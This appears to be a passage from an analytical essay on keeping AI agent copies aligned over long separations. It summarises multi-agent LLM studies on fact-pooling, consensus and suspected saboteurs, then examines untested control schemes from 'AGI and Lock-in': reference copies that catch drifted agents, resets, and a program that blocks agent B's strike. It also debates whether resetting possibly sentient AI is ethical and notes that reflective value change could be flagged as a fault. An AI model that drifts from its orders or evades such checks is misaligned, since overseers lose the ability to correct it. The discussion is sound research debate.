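Without intervention, groups of language-model agents often fail to bring up the facts that matter. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 problems in which each agent held some facts that the others lacked. Groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had every fact.

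The agents mostly talked about what they all already knew. On 18 of the problems, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, and accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A lighter rule, that each agent first share one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, brought three models to between 73 and 80 percent. Larger groups did worse, with discussion adding 35 points for three agents and less than one point for seven.

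Sharing information may not be enough when the agents have to calculate with what they receive. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,620 experiments in which up to 100 agents each held part of the data for a problem such as sorting a list. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9 percent of the time. The agents exchanged plenty of information but often failed to combine it correctly. On the hardest problems, groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

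AI agents have difficulty agreeing even when they have no facts to establish. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of the numbers their members had started with, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. The groups succeeded in 41.6 percent of 600 runs. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time.

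Suspicion made agreement less likely. The larger of the two models agreed in 75.4 percent of runs when its instructions did not mention saboteurs, and in 59.1 percent when they said there might be some, although there were none. Reunited copies would have stronger reasons to suspect one another than the copies in these runs did.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents failed to agree in cases where theory guarantees that agreement is possible despite some hostile members. Adding filters from classical consensus algorithms restored agreement when every agent could communicate directly with every other, and improved it in sparser networks.

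A vote among the copies would be risky too, since most of them may have drifted the same way. Mansuri and colleagues worked out when a correct minority can win a group over. Agents must hide their disagreement less often than

c* = γ / (γ + a),

where *a* is the chance that an agent who goes along with the majority also comes to believe it, and γ measures how strongly reconsidering favours the right answer over the wrong one. If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 55 percent. In their experiments, telling agents to answer honestly helped. Switching off the models' reasoning also helped, because models that reasoned were quicker to adopt the majority's answer.

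The models in these groups had not been separated beforehand, and many were small or are now out of date. Current models may pool facts better. But the logs of reunited copies already exist as files, so ordinary software can merge them without discussion. A reference copy at the coordinator's site can then judge the merged log, so no vote is needed.

### What exists outside the paper

Checksums are routine, and developers use resets in long coding tasks. Researchers have tested reminders, monitoring of internal activity and the pooling of facts in the laboratory, but not on copies returning from a long separation. Developers also use AI systems to watch other agents for misbehaviour. This is related to supervision by less-informed copies, but such a monitor doesn't usually have to decide whether an agent has drifted or has learned something.

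The core of the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* seems to be untested. There is no published trial of giving freshly started reference copies the evidence in different orders to catch a drifted agent, or of having a whole population of agents obey a central interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that an institution with enough time and money could probably make such methods work. An originator with three copies and a limited budget would have to use weaker methods.

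### Resetting a mind that might matter

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some of their tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. AI systems might also be *moral patients*, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If B is one, resetting it after five years could destroy its memories of those years and whatever it has come to care about. The check raises the same question because it starts six reference copies and stops them after a few answers.

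They respond that careless treatment of AI systems that might be sentient could do enormous harm, but that what harms a very different mind may differ from what harms a person, and that it might be possible to design systems for which resets are harmless. They add that unscrupulous institutions could use these methods whatever the ethics, so it is worth knowing whether the methods would work. That is a good reason to study resets, but not to use them. Designing systems to be unharmed by resets would justify using them only if the originator knew the design had succeeded, and nobody knows how to establish that.

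An originator could easily reduce the possible harm by having the program that blocks B's strike store B's present state instead of erasing B. Someone could then resume B later, and a fresh copy could take over the watch in the meantime. Storage would also preserve the evidence of how B changed.

Finnveden and colleagues also point out that methods that prevent drift prevent changes that come from reflection, and they hope that many institutions would want to be open to such changes. This difficulty would remain even if no AI system had interests of its own. If B concluded after years of thought that punishing X's citizens was wrong, the reference copies would find that it had broken its order, and the check would treat its conclusion as a fault.
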